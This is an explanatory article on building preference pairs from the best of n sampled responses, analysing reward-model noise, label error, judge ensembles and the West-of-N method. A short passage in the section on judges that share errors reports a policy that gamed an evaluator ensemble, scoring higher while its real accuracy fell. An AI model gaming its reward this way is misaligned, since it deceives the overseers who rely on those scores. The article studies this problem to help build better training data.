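# Choosing the best of n sampled responses for preference pairs: does a larger n reduce reward-model noise?

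## How preference pairs are built from a pool of sampled responses

A preference pair is a piece of training data for a language model, made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). After a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, developers train it on large sets of these pairs to move its answers towards what people want. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite apology and a new deadline, while the rejected response tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it.

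People can label preference pairs by hand, but this is slow and expensive, and many pipelines now build them automatically. The developer samples a pool of n responses to each prompt, scores them with a second model, and uses the top-scored response as the chosen one. The scores contain errors, and it isn't obvious whether a larger pool makes the resulting pairs more or less reliable.

### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

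The scoring model is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how good people would judge the response to be. The true reward is the quality that this number is meant to estimate. Nobody can observe it directly, so developers estimate it from comparisons in which a person reads two responses and picks the better one.

The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results, connects comparisons to scores. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

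$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each response's true reward plus a random disturbance, then picks the response with the higher perceived value. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of preferring A is exactly the expression above. Under this formula, people sometimes pick the worse response, and they do so more often when the two true rewards are close.

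To build a reward model, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that reads its internal state at the last token and outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For each comparison this means minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

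The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so responses to different prompts that both score 4 may not be equally good. These scores are for ranking responses within a pool. Some pipelines skip the training and prompt a general-purpose language model to grade each response. Lambert treats such a judge as a kind of reward model, and the term covers both here.

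### What DPO does with a pair

The older way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning: the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs much as one would train a classifier. The language model in training is the policy. For a prompt x with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the loss is

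$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

π(y_c | x) is the probability that the policy writes the chosen response, and π_ref(y_c | x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training stage. Their ratio is the factor by which training has changed that response's probability, and its logarithm is zero when the probability has not changed. The second fraction is the same ratio for the rejected response. The parameter β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model.

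The loss has the same form as the reward model's, with β times a log-ratio in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the reinforcement-learning goal of maximising reward r minus β times the policy's divergence from the reference model. Under the best policy, each response's probability is its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels.

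A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowers that of the rejected response by 3. With β at 0.1, the loss is still 0.47 and training keeps widening the gap between the two responses. With β at 0.5, the loss is already down to 0.08, so further training widens the gap much less.

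Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the policy's log-ratios rank the pair in the opposite order from its label. With noisy data, this means that a wrong label produces the largest update when the policy had ranked the two responses correctly. The loss also doesn't include the reward model's scores, so a pair with nearly equal scores counts the same way as a pair with very different scores.

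### From a prompt to a pair

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Take a prompt from a large collection.
2. Sample n responses from the policy, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Score every response with the reward model.
4. Mark the top-scored response as chosen.
5. Pick a rejected response from the others.
6. Once every prompt has its pair, train the policy on the pairs with DPO.

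Responses sampled from the policy are called on-policy. Xiao and colleagues say that the pool usually contains n = 5 responses, which is enough for a significant gain in practice.

The rejected response in step 5 can be chosen in at least two ways. Best-vs-worst pairing, which Xiao and colleagues describe as conventional, uses the lowest-scored response in the pool. Best-vs-random pairing draws at random from the responses scored below the top one. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used the random rule in *Zephyr* to train a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Their pool held four responses per prompt, written by four other language models and scored by GPT-4. They preferred a random rejected response because it made the data more diverse and the DPO task harder.

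Lambert's book compares the two rules using a small example table of scores for five prompts with four responses each. The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score.

| Prompt | Scores in the pool | Chosen | Margin, best-vs-worst | Average margin, best-vs-random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
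| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

The chosen responses are the same under both rules. Best-vs-worst gives an average margin of 0.48, compared with 0.33 for the other rule. It also uses the scores to select both the chosen and the rejected response, so an undeserved low score can put a response in the pair as easily as an undeserved high one.

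In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe the whole training process for two Japanese language models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), they sampled four responses per prompt from each model. gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave each response a whole-number helpfulness score from 1 to 10, or a safety score from 1 to 5 if the prompt was about safety. The highest-scored response became the chosen one and the lowest-scored the rejected one.

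Whole-number scores produce ties. In that case the team picked one chosen response from those tied at the top and up to two rejected responses from those tied at the bottom, so one pool could yield two pairs. They also dropped a good deal of data:

- For helpfulness, they kept a prompt only if its best score was above 6 and the gap between best and worst was at least 2. A pool with scores of 9, 8, 8 and 8 gave no pair.
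- For safety, the best score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1.
- They discarded any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit the effect of length on the judge.

This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. The team ran DPO for two passes over the data, with β at 0.5 and the fine-tuned model as the reference. The gap rule matters for noise because a small error in one score can reverse a pair with a gap of 1 much more easily than one with a gap of 5.

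The same sample-and-score procedure is also used to answer users' queries, and people often discuss both uses under the same name. In best-of-n sampling, as Lambert describes it, the system samples n responses to a query and shows the user the top-scored one, without changing the model's weights. Lambert notes that related techniques are often behind the "Pro" tiers of chat products. This use requires n responses for every query, and a scoring mistake spoils only one answer. For training, the developer samples the responses once, but a mistake influences the weights and can affect later answers to quite different prompts. Training on pairs also requires a rejected response, which best-of-n sampling doesn't use. So even if a larger n gives users better answers, it may not give better training data.

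### Score error, systematic bias and label error

Writers on this subject use the word "noise" for at least three different things, and a larger pool affects each of them differently.

Score error is a response's score minus its true reward. If a response has a true reward of 6 and the reward model gives it a 7, the score error is +1. Score error doesn't always cause a pair to be mislabeled. If another response to the same prompt has a true reward of 5 and gets a 5.5, both scores are wrong, but the better response still has the higher score and is correctly labeled as preferred.

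Systematic bias is score error that follows some feature of the response, such as its length or formatting. If a reward model adds half a point for every bulleted list, every answer with three lists scores 1.5 points too high. Random errors tend to cancel over many responses, but this error does not. It does cancel within a pool if every response has the same number of lists, because the pairing depends only on score differences. The bias distorts the pairs when responses vary in the feature, and the LLM-jp-4 length rule is meant to remove such variation from the pairs.

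A pair has a label error when the response marked as chosen is actually the worse of the two. Suppose two responses deserve a 6 and a 5, but the reward model scores them 5.5 and 5.8. Both scores are nearly right, yet the worse response becomes the chosen one and DPO trains the policy towards it. A reward model can make large score errors but few label errors if its mistakes push both scores in the same direction. It can also make many label errors with only small score errors if the responses are nearly equal in quality. Those label errors do less harm, since the policy learns to prefer something only slightly worse.

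### AlpacaEval 2 as a measure of the result

Most of the experiments on pool size use AlpacaEval 2 to test whether better pairs make a better policy. In this test, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the model answers 805 fixed instructions that a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, has already answered. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares each pair of answers and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model identical to the baseline gets 50%.

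The raw win rate depends heavily on length. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be as concise as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from which model wrote the answer, how much longer the answer is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate as though both answers were equally long, which gives the length-controlled win rate. With this correction, the scores under the two instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

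In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on best-vs-worst pairs from pools of five responses. In the runs on their easier prompts, the raw win rate rose from 10.9% to an average of 32.1%, while the average answer grew from 1,115 to 2,112 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose from 18.1% to 29.5%, so correcting for length cuts the gain in percentage points by about half.

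The corrected figure has weaknesses too. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that one can estimate the effect of length only for a model that writes both long and short answers, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model does. Dubois and colleagues say they correct only for length, on fairly simple English instructions, and don't address other problems with judge models, such as their tendency to favour their own outputs. In their preliminary tests, this tendency was real but often smaller than the differences between models, and the ranking of five models stayed the same under three different judges.

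Alignment also involves more than winning such comparisons. Zeng and colleagues loosely define it as a guarantee that a system produces what its user intends or prefers without side effects such as deception or manipulation. AlpacaEval 2 mostly measures helpfulness. A persuasive false answer can win a comparison if the judge misses the falsehood, and the benchmark's 805 short exchanges provide little evidence of how a model behaves when it has something to hide. Tunstall and colleagues warn that their work does not address safety and that AlpacaEval's prompts may not represent real use.

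If the benchmark's judge and the reward model share a bias, such as one towards confident, tidy prose, a policy that has learned the bias will score higher on the benchmark, and an experiment on pool size will record that as an improvement. Using separate judges for selection and testing only partly helps. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to choose the training pairs and GPT-5.4 to grade the finished models' conversations, but two language models can easily share a bias.

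### What people hope a larger pool will do

Developers raise n in the hope of cleaner data. Lambert writes that successful versions of a related method, which trains only on the top-scored responses, have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, and that using too few makes training "biased and/or noisy". Lambert later adds that more responses help only if the reward model can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao and colleagues also aim to improve alignment by sampling more responses per prompt.

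"Cleaner" can mean several things, however. It may mean that the chosen response has a higher true reward than the best of a smaller pool would have, that its score is closer to its true reward, that fewer pairs carry label errors, or that the reward model's biases have less influence on which responses win. Often it means that the trained policy does better on a benchmark. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the rest. The response chosen from a pool of 64 might be better than one chosen from a pool of 4, yet have a score that overstates its quality by more. A set of pairs might contain almost no label errors and still teach the policy mainly to write longer responses.

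## What picking the top score does to scoring error

Probability theory answers some of these questions without an experiment. The simplest case is a reward model with no errors, where every score equals the true reward. Adding errors to this case shows which effects of a larger n come from the errors and which would occur anyway.

### The best of n with perfect scores

Suppose we sample n responses to a prompt, then one more from the same policy. Each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, so the extra one is best with probability 1/(n + 1). The best of the first n therefore beats the extra one with probability n/(n + 1), which is 83% for n = 5.

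A policy that always gave the best of n answers would behave differently from the original policy. Researchers usually measure this difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. They take a response from the new policy, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, take the logarithm, and average over many responses. Identical policies have a KL divergence of zero. A high value means the change may have had unintended effects on the model's abilities or habits.

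To find the KL divergence of best-of-n, let u be the share of the original policy's responses that score below a given response. As Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show, picking the best of n multiplies that response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely as before, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. With n = 64, even the response at the 90th percentile becomes 12 times less likely, because something better nearly always turns up. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, log n + (n − 1) log u. Among top responses log u averages −1/n, which gives

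$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

with natural logarithms.

| n | Win rate against a fresh response | KL divergence from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

Going from 4 to 64 responses adds about 18 percentage points to the win rate and multiplies the KL divergence by five. Gui and colleagues derived the policy with the highest possible win rate at a given KL divergence and found that best-of-n trails it by less than one percentage point. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy about 67.5%.

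This result is about win rate, which ignores how much better the winner is. Best-of-n can fall noticeably short of the highest average reward available at its KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses, with rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, where the policy produces the best one 5% of the time. In that example, the gap stays large until n reaches about 50.

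Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that both formulas are also upper limits. They are nearly exact when the policy rarely writes the same response twice and ties are rare. If a policy can give only two answers, each half the time, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 and the win rate never exceeds 75%, however large the pool. A prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" comes close to this case because most responses will give the same answer, so sampling 64 instead of 4 gains very little.

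A policy trained on preference pairs may end up far from the best-of-n policy. Gui and colleagues calculated that in an exact best-of-n policy, the log-ratio of the best response exceeds that of the worst by an average of 1 at n = 2, 18 at n = 8, and nearly 300 at n = 64. DPO doesn't aim for a specific gap. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst of 8 responses, they treated one reward model's scores as the truth for both choosing the pairs and testing the result, so the labels contained no errors by design. DPO settings that reached win rates comparable to those of their own method still nearly doubled the average response length. Their method, which adds ordinary training on the chosen response, kept the length much closer to the original. So some unwanted changes in a trained policy would appear even with a perfect reward model.

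### When the scores contain errors

Now suppose that each score is the true reward plus a random error:

$$S = T + E$$

T and E are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rewards are measured in standard deviations of true reward among the policy's responses to the prompt. Half of the variance in scores comes from true reward and half from error.

The scores have variance 2, so their standard deviation is √2. The top score in the pool therefore averages √2·κₙ, where κₙ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of κₙ is 1.16 for n = 5 and 2.34 for n = 64.

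How much of that score is real? T and E have the same distribution, and nothing in the score distinguishes one from the other. On average, each accounts for half of any given score. The expected true reward of the chosen response is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\kappa_n}{2} = 0.707\,\kappa_n$$

and its expected score error is exactly the same. The next table gives the resulting figures, which come from calculation and not from measurements of a real reward model.

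| n | κₙ | Average top score | True reward of the pick | Score error of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

Raising n from 5 to 64 doubles both the true reward of the chosen response and the amount by which its score overstates that reward. A response drawn at random has an average error of zero. The errors of chosen responses vary less as n grows, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 at n = 64 compared with 1 at n = 1, but only because nearly all of them are now overestimates.

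Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It is closely related to the winner's curse in economics, where auction winners overpay because they had the most optimistic estimate. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who described the effect in 2006. Three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate is correct on average with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so selecting it introduces a bias that the individual estimates don't have.

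The even split between reward and error is an assumption, and reward models may do better or worse. Let h be the share of the variance in scores that comes from true reward, and σ the standard deviation of the scores. Then the chosen response has a true reward of hσκₙ and a score error of (1 − h)σκₙ. If the errors have four times the variance of the true rewards, the pick from a pool of 64 has a true reward of 1.05, and its score overstates this by 4.19. If they have a quarter of the variance, its true reward is 2.10 and the overstatement is 0.52. Since n affects both terms only through the common factor κₙ, a larger pool doesn't change the share of the top score that comes from true reward, which only better scoring can increase.

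Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this formula in experiments where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. Each round produces four rewrites and scores them on a small set of test questions, and the best-scoring rewrite may replace the current instructions. To estimate true quality, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. With 16 test questions, the winner's true lead over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. The normal model predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings, or 0.034 when they replaced the normal curve with the actual spread of effects. The candidates are instructions rather than responses, so the experiment supports the formula but doesn't provide an estimate of h for a reward model.

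The model's other weakness is that it assumes errors are as large for top-scoring responses as for ordinary ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a case in which a prediction model's average error on past data can be made arbitrarily small, yet the option it ranks highest is worth nothing. Average error is therefore a poor guide to the error on the top-scoring response, which is the one selected. If score errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, true reward can stop rising as n grows.

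### Why label errors fall while score errors grow

In the same model, the probability of a label error depends only on the margin. Each response's true reward is centred on half its score, with variance ½ around that value. The difference between the two true rewards is then centred on half the margin, with variance 1, so

$$P(\text{label error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\text{margin}}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. A margin of 1 leaves a 31% chance that the label is wrong, a margin of 2 leaves 16%, and a margin of 4 leaves 2%.

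For a pool of two, there is a shortcut. The label is wrong only if the difference in errors points the opposite way from the difference in true rewards and is also larger. Each of those has a probability of one half, so 25% of labels are wrong. For larger pools, one has to average the formula over the margins that the pool produces. These figures are again calculations from the model:

| n | Label errors, best-vs-worst | Label errors, best-vs-random |
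|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 11% | 21% |
| 5 | 8% | 20% |
| 16 | 1.3% | 14% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 9% |

A larger pool gives more accurate labels even though it gives less accurate scores for the selected responses. Under best-vs-worst pairing with n = 64, the chosen response scores 1.66 too high on average and the rejected one 1.66 too low, so the margin averages 6.63 when the true difference is 3.31. A difference of 3.31 standard deviations is still very large, and the label is correct as long as the chosen response is the better one.

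Best-vs-random pairing improves much more slowly as n grows, because the rejected response is ordinary. The chosen response is 1.66 above the policy's average, with some spread, and about one ordinary response in eleven is truly better than the chosen one. Random rejected responses add variety but also lead to more wrong labels, and increasing n only partly fixes this.

A noisier reward model mislabels more pairs, but its labels still improve as n grows. If the errors have four times the variance of the true rewards, 35% of best-vs-worst pairs are mislabeled at n = 2, 22% at n = 5 and 5% at n = 64.

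The inflated margins don't enter DPO's loss, but they matter when a developer filters pairs by margin, as the LLM-jp-4 team did. Suppose all the responses to a prompt are equally good and the score errors have a standard deviation of 1. The gap between the highest and lowest scores will average 2.1 in a pool of 4 and 4.7 in a pool of 64. A filter that requires a gap of 3 would discard most such pairs from pools of 4 and keep nearly all from pools of 64, even though the labels are random in both cases. A developer who raises n should therefore raise the threshold too.

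### Scoring the same response several times

Averaging is the usual way to reduce random error. If a response receives k scores with independent errors, the average has an error variance of 1/k. The developer can then spend a fixed number of scorings either on many responses scored once or on fewer responses scored repeatedly. With 64 scorings, the model gives:

| Responses | Scorings of each | True reward of the pick | Score error of the pick |
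|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 32 | 2 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Sixteen responses scored four times each give a pick nearly as good as 64 scored once, with a quarter of the generation, and the top score overstates the pick's quality by less than a quarter as much. Thirty-two responses scored twice give a slightly better pick than either. Below about 16 responses, the pool limits the quality of the pick, because more careful scoring can't improve on the best response in it. Averaging repeated scores also reduces label errors. For best-vs-random pairs, the label error rate is between 5% and 6% with 16 responses scored four times, compared with 9% with 64 scored once.

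Hu and Tang's experiments show the same effect in practice, since each added test question is another measurement of every candidate. In their preregistered runs, the final instruction's score on the selection questions exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Whether generation or scoring costs more depends on the scorer. A conventional reward model needs a single pass through the network for each response, as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out. A judge that writes out its reasoning may produce as much text as the response itself. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, express the total cost as

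$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

for S responses with V judgments each, where λ is the length of a judgment relative to a response. If the two are equally long, 64 responses judged once cost 128 units and 32 responses judged twice cost 96, so under independent errors the second option is both cheaper and slightly better.

Singhi and colleagues measured the best way to split a budget between generating solutions and judging them, using mathematics problems with up to 256 solutions and 32 judgments of each. As the budget grew, it was best to increase both, with solutions growing 1.5 to 2 times as fast as judgments. At small budgets, they found it better to skip the judge and take the most common final answer. This only works for problems with a single short answer, which most prompts in alignment training don't have.

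### When a second score adds nothing

All of this requires repeated scores of the same response to have independent errors. A conventional reward model is deterministic, so it gives the same text the same score every time, and averaging those scores does not reduce the error. Its errors look random only across different responses.

A judge that samples its reasoning gives varying answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority for that pair, and on 28% of the pairs more than a fifth did. A majority vote needed 11 trials to match the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, reduced the disagreement but didn't end it. Yagubyan chose pairs of nearly equal quality, which the judges scored at about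 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the disagreement would probably be lower for best-vs-worst pairs. The test also measures only whether a judge agrees with itself, so a judge that picks the worse response 90% of the time would look very reliable after 11 votes.

Some systems make repeated scoring part of the design. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes principles and critiques before it gives a score. Its developers sample up to 32 judgments, rate them with a second model, and take a vote among only the better-rated half. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a way to vary a conventional reward model's scores, using several differently worded instructions and random variations in its output layer, and then average them. According to the paper, a single model treated this way can still have systematic biases.

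### Errors that judges share

Using several different reward models, known as an ensemble, ought to go further, since different models might make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error on a response into a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own. If J models score the response and their own errors are independent with equal variance, the average has an error variance of

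$$\text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Adding more models shrinks the second term but not the first. The same formula applies to repeated runs of one judge, where c is the part of the response's score that stays the same across runs and u is the part that varies randomly from run to run.

If judges share half of the error variance, scoring 64 responses once each is the best of the three ways to use 64 scorings. The pick is then truly worth 1.66, compared with 1.56 for 32 responses scored twice and 1.39 for 16 scored four times. Even with unlimited judges, the pick from 16 responses would be worth only 1.44. A second score is therefore worth less than the extra responses, whereas it was worth more when errors were independent. Repeated scoring still reduces the overstatement, from 1.66 with 64 responses scored once to 0.87 with 16 scored four times.

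How much error do judges share in reality? One common measure is the effective number of independent judges,

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J - 1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. As J grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones and sets a ceiling of 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, where independent judges would have been on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%.

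Those were not preference judgments, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found similar results on preference pairs. They made ten judges from five open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt, and the panel's effective size was 3.5 independent judges. Changing the prompt style made no difference to how strongly two judges' errors correlated. Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three had an effective size of 1.4. Independence is only useful in judges that are also fairly accurate. Adding weaker judges to a panel of frontier models raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

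These studies count right and wrong verdicts, while selection from a pool depends on errors in numerical scores. Afrin and Shihab's own test is closer to pool selection. They had a small language model write up to 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and compared five reward models used singly and in combination. On the 120 held-out problems, averaging all five scores substantially reduced how much the chosen answer's score overstated its quality, but raised the share of correct picks by only 2.8 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The small model solved just 3% of the problems per attempt, so the pool often contained no right answer. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores picked clearly better answers than a plain average.

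Judges can make the same mistake about length. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares people's and language models' ratings of how verbose the same answers are. The models' ratings correlated at 0.87 with the answers' actual length, and the people's at only 0.44. If judges tie other qualities to length in the same way, adding judges won't reduce that shared error. If the whole score error in the model above were a shared preference for longer answers, the pick from a pool of 64 would be 1.66 standard deviations longer than the policy's average response, whether one judge scored the pool or fifty did.

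The problem gets worse when training continues against the same ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded a model using several evaluators at once. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell. The model had learned to produce answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

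Developers sometimes discard responses on which the scores from an ensemble of reward models diverge. Afrin and Shihab prove that this disagreement cannot reveal error that all the models share. Whatever scores the models give a response, they would give the same scores if its true reward were one point lower and every model's error on it were one point higher, so the disagreement would be the same too. To tell the two situations apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a careful human rating or, for mathematics and code, a check of the answer itself.

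## West-of-N: labels that grow more accurate as the pool grows

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that a larger pool reduces noise. In its experiments with real language models, the labels on best-vs-worst pairs become more accurate as n grows, as the normal-error calculations predict. The paper uses these pairs to train a new reward model, not to train a policy with DPO.

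West-of-N is a form of self-training, in which one model labels new data and a second model learns from both those labels and the original ones. The name combines "best-of-n" and "worst-of-n".

### How the method picks a pair

1. Train a base preference model on pairs that people have labeled. It reads a prompt and two responses, and outputs the probability that a person would prefer the first response.
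2. Take a new prompt and sample n responses from the policy.
3. Find the two responses whose order the base model is most confident about, and mark them as chosen and rejected.
4. Optionally, drop the pair if it fails a filter.
5. After doing this for every prompt, train a new reward model on the human pairs and the new pairs, in equal numbers.

The base model compares responses instead of scoring each one separately. Pace and colleagues chose this design because models that don't have to place all responses on a single scale can be more accurate. The new reward model does score each response separately, since reinforcement learning needs one number per response.

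Comparing every pair in a pool of 64 responses would take 2,016 comparisons, so Pace and colleagues ran an elimination tournament instead. They first paired the responses at random for 32 matches. The winners then played each other until one was left, which became the chosen response. The losers also played each other, but the loser of each match advanced, until one response had lost every match and became the rejected one. This takes 94 comparisons in total. A good response that loses its first match by mistake can no longer be chosen, but it would have to lose five more matches to become the rejected response.

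West-of-N filters the pairs in two ways. The confidence filter keeps the pairs for which the base model's confidence is highest. The likelihood filter adds up the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the two responses and drops the pairs with the lowest totals, because the policy would rarely generate such responses. Pace and colleagues set both cut-offs as quantiles, chosen by performance on validation data. A quantile keeps the same share of pairs at any n, so it doesn't need to be raised as n grows, as a fixed margin would.

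### The guarantee and its assumptions

Pace and colleagues also prove a theorem about label accuracy. Let P\*(A ≻ B) be the true probability that a person prefers A to B, and P_θ(A ≻ B) the base model's estimate. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every prompt and every pair of responses. Then, as n grows without limit, the selected pair satisfies

$$P^*(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \geq 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

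The proof is short. Call the selected responses C and R, and let A and B be any other pair in the pool.

- The true probability for the selected pair is at most ε below the estimate, so P\*(C ≻ R) ≥ P_θ(C ≻ R) − ε.
- The base model selected C and R because no pair in the pool had a higher estimate, so P_θ(C ≻ R) ≥ P_θ(A ≻ B).
- The estimate for A and B is at most ε below their true probability, so P_θ(A ≻ B) ≥ P\*(A ≻ B) − ε.

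Together these give P\*(C ≻ R) ≥ P\*(A ≻ B) − 2ε. As n grows, the pool eventually includes every response the policy can write, so A and B can be any pair. If people would always agree on the order of some pair, then P\*(A ≻ B) is 1 for that pair and the theorem follows.

The three steps hold for a pool of any size. A larger n helps only by making the pool more likely to contain two responses whose order is obvious. The first version of the paper stated the theorem without the limit in n, which cannot be right for small pools. If a pool contains just two equally good responses, even a perfect base model produces a label that only half of people agree with.

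In the theorem, a label's accuracy is the probability that a person would agree with it. With ε = 0.1, that probability is at least 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the response most people prefer has the higher true reward, so there is no label error in the sense used here. The same is true for any ε below 0.25. With ε = 0.3, the guaranteed minimum falls to 40%, so most people might prefer the rejected response, and at ε = 0.5 the minimum is zero.

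Real base models are unlikely to meet the condition on ε. The base models used by Pace and colleagues agreed with held-out human labels 72.5% of the time on summaries, 66.9% on helpfulness and 71.4% on harmlessness. Some of the misses reflect disagreement among people, but these rates are averages, and the theorem depends on the error for the worst pair. If the base model estimates a preference probability of 95% for a pair whose true probability is 30%, then ε is at least 0.65 and the guarantee is useless. The method also selects the pair with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick overconfident mistakes like this one.

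The proof also assumes that the order of at least one pair is certain. If the policy's responses to a prompt are all fairly similar, people might agree on even the clearest pair only 75% of the time. The guarantee is then 0.75 − 2ε, or 0.55 when ε = 0.1.

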